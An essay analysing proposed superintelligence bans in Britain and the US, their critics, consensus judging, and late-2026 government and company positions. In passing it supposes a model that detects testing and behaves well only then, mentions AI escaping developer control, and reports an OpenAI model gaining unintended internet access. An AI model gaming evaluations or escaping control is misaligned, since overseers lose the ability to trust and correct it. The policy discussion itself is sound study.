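ControlAI's draft is broad. It lists "precursor skills", including the ability to break into computer systems, obtain money or design dangerous technology without meaningful human direction. Deliberately improving such a skill, even with good intentions, counts as helping to develop a superintelligence, which carries a maximum penalty of life imprisonment. A security company that trained an AI to break into its clients' systems in order to repair the weaknesses would be taking a serious legal risk.

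The draft also outlaws work towards AI that does AI research with "material autonomy". A laboratory might avoid this offence by having a person approve the plan at every important stage. That would slow the research, as the drafters presumably intend.

The American bill has a similar problem, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026). It prohibits any system with one or more of six traits that "could lead to" superintelligence. The first is the ability to automate AI research or greatly speed it up. But the bill's sponsors said in September that existing models "can automate research to build smarter AI", so by their own description the bill would outlaw systems that companies already have. Reason also objects that prosecutors could charge people who were merely reckless.

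The sponsors could reply that a ban which waits for a finished superintelligence would come too late. There is some evidence that the first trait matters. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI, estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in an earlier period, mostly because the company used AI in its research. But that supports regulating automated research, not a rule so broad that nobody can tell which existing products it covers. Greg Casar, the bill's sponsor in the House of Representatives, has since proposed a "skinny bill" limited to AI that repeatedly designs better AI.

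### Critics who would regulate without a ban

Some critics accept that superintelligence is possible but think it is too early to make rules. Michael Littman, an American computer scientist, compared proposals for specific safety mechanisms to designing airbags before anyone had thought of cars. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy also quote a critic who pointed out that nobody made rules for aeroplanes before working out how they would fly. But early aeroplanes mostly endangered the people in them, so society could learn from crashes. The comparison fails if the first serious accident with a superintelligence could leave no chance to learn from it.

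A second group wants evidence first. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a US Senate bill whose text is on congress.wiki, would set up a government programme to test advanced systems. The programme would help Congress judge whether these systems might become superintelligent or escape human control, and would develop options for preventing this, including nationalisation. Testing would produce evidence that a ban might prevent anyone from gathering. But development would continue in the meantime, and systems might improve faster than officials could test them.

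*UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports that the British government declined to support the superintelligence bill but was exploring narrower action on particular threats to national security. Such action could deal with an AI that helps people make weapons, but it would do less about a system that escapes its developer's control.

### Who would judge, and on what evidence

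The Statement does not specify who would decide whether scientists had reached a consensus. Suppose a government asks 100 experts and requires 90 to agree that a design is safe. If 11 of them believe, like Yampolskiy, that no superintelligence can ever be controlled, no evidence about the design could satisfy the rule, and the moratorium would become a permanent ban. If the government left those 11 off the panel, critics would accuse it of picking experts to get the answer it wanted.

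The American bill would create a board of independent experts to advise a new federal agency. In LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025), Alex Sobel, the Labour MP who introduced ControlAI's bill in Britain, proposed the government's AI Security Institute as the regulator. Either body could assess the evidence, but one country's experts would have trouble speaking for scientists worldwide. It would help if a treaty named the judges and the required majority before anyone had a system that needed approval.

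Public support is just as hard to define, though it is easier to measure. *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, cites a poll in which 64 per cent agreed with the Statement's position and 5 per cent supported the status quo. A poll in one country cannot establish consent to a risk that everyone would share, and the Statement does not specify whether a vote, a treaty or a series of polls would be enough.

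It is harder to say whether anyone could show that a superintelligence was safe while building one was illegal. A ban on developing autonomous weapons prevents the tests that could show the ban was a mistake. With superintelligence, the decisive test may itself be the disaster, so allowing development would not produce the evidence safely either. Researchers would have to rely on theory and on experiments with weaker systems, such as testing whether a method that keeps one model honest also works on its more capable successors. Five successes in a row would be encouraging, but the sixth model might be the first to detect that it was being tested and behave well only during the test.

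Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy reply to Littman that AI safety researchers have already published a great deal without a superintelligence to study. The number of papers does not show that the work is succeeding, and Yampolskiy said in 2026 that he knew of no proposed control mechanism that would scale to a superintelligence.

The Statement would leave experiments on weaker systems lawful, so its first condition is possible to meet. The two bills would make it harder to meet, since much of this work needs models with the abilities they restrict. ControlAI's draft goes further, because a court deciding whether a developer was reckless could count precautions in the developer's favour only if they were meant to prevent a superintelligence, not to manage the risks of having one. That makes sense if Yampolskiy is right that control is impossible, but if he is wrong, the law discourages the work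 that might show he is. The draft has no clause for lifting the ban, so Parliament would have to repeal the law to end it.

### Bills, governments and companies in late 2026

Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar unveiled the American bill on 23 September 2026. It would ban superintelligence permanently and pause the development of other advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules. Individuals who violated it could go to prison for up to 20 years. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, gave it little chance of passing the Republican-controlled Congress. Some employees of leading AI companies endorsed the bill, including a safety researcher at OpenAI. President Trump has resisted calls for more oversight, including from the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. Casar thinks some Republicans might support his narrower bill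 in the Congress that meets in January 2027.

Sobel introduced the British bill on 8 September 2026. More than 70 members of both houses of Parliament, including 15 former ministers, then asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham to support it and to seek an international agreement during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. The government answered that the bill was not the right approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). Sobel counts more than 125 parliamentarians behind ControlAI's campaign, but that figure refers to support for binding regulation of the most powerful AI, a weaker demand than a ban. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI* notes that bills from individual members very rarely become law in Britain.

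On 30 November Burnham called for nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, according to the Prime Minister's Office in *We need to draw a line in the sand*. Britain will use its G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, risk disclosure and independent checks. This meets part of the request for international action but does not prohibit superintelligence.

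China's position is harder to establish. Stanisland Magazine's *AI Bill* (2026) quotes President Xi Jinping as believing that AI will "always remain under human control". If Xi meant this as a forecast, it is the opposite of Yampolskiy's claim and no better supported, but he may have meant it as a demand. Neither the United States nor China has offered to stop, and a treaty without them would not bind the countries most able to build a superintelligence.

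Companies have also made conditional promises. Anthropic said in 2023 that it would pause scaling up its models, or delay their release, if they outpaced its safeguards. Meta and OpenAI made similar commitments in 2025. Sanders's office says that none of the three has taken meaningful steps to honour these commitments. That claim is too strong for OpenAI. The company's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes how it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026, after one of them gained limited internet access. But OpenAI decided for itself when to stop and resume.
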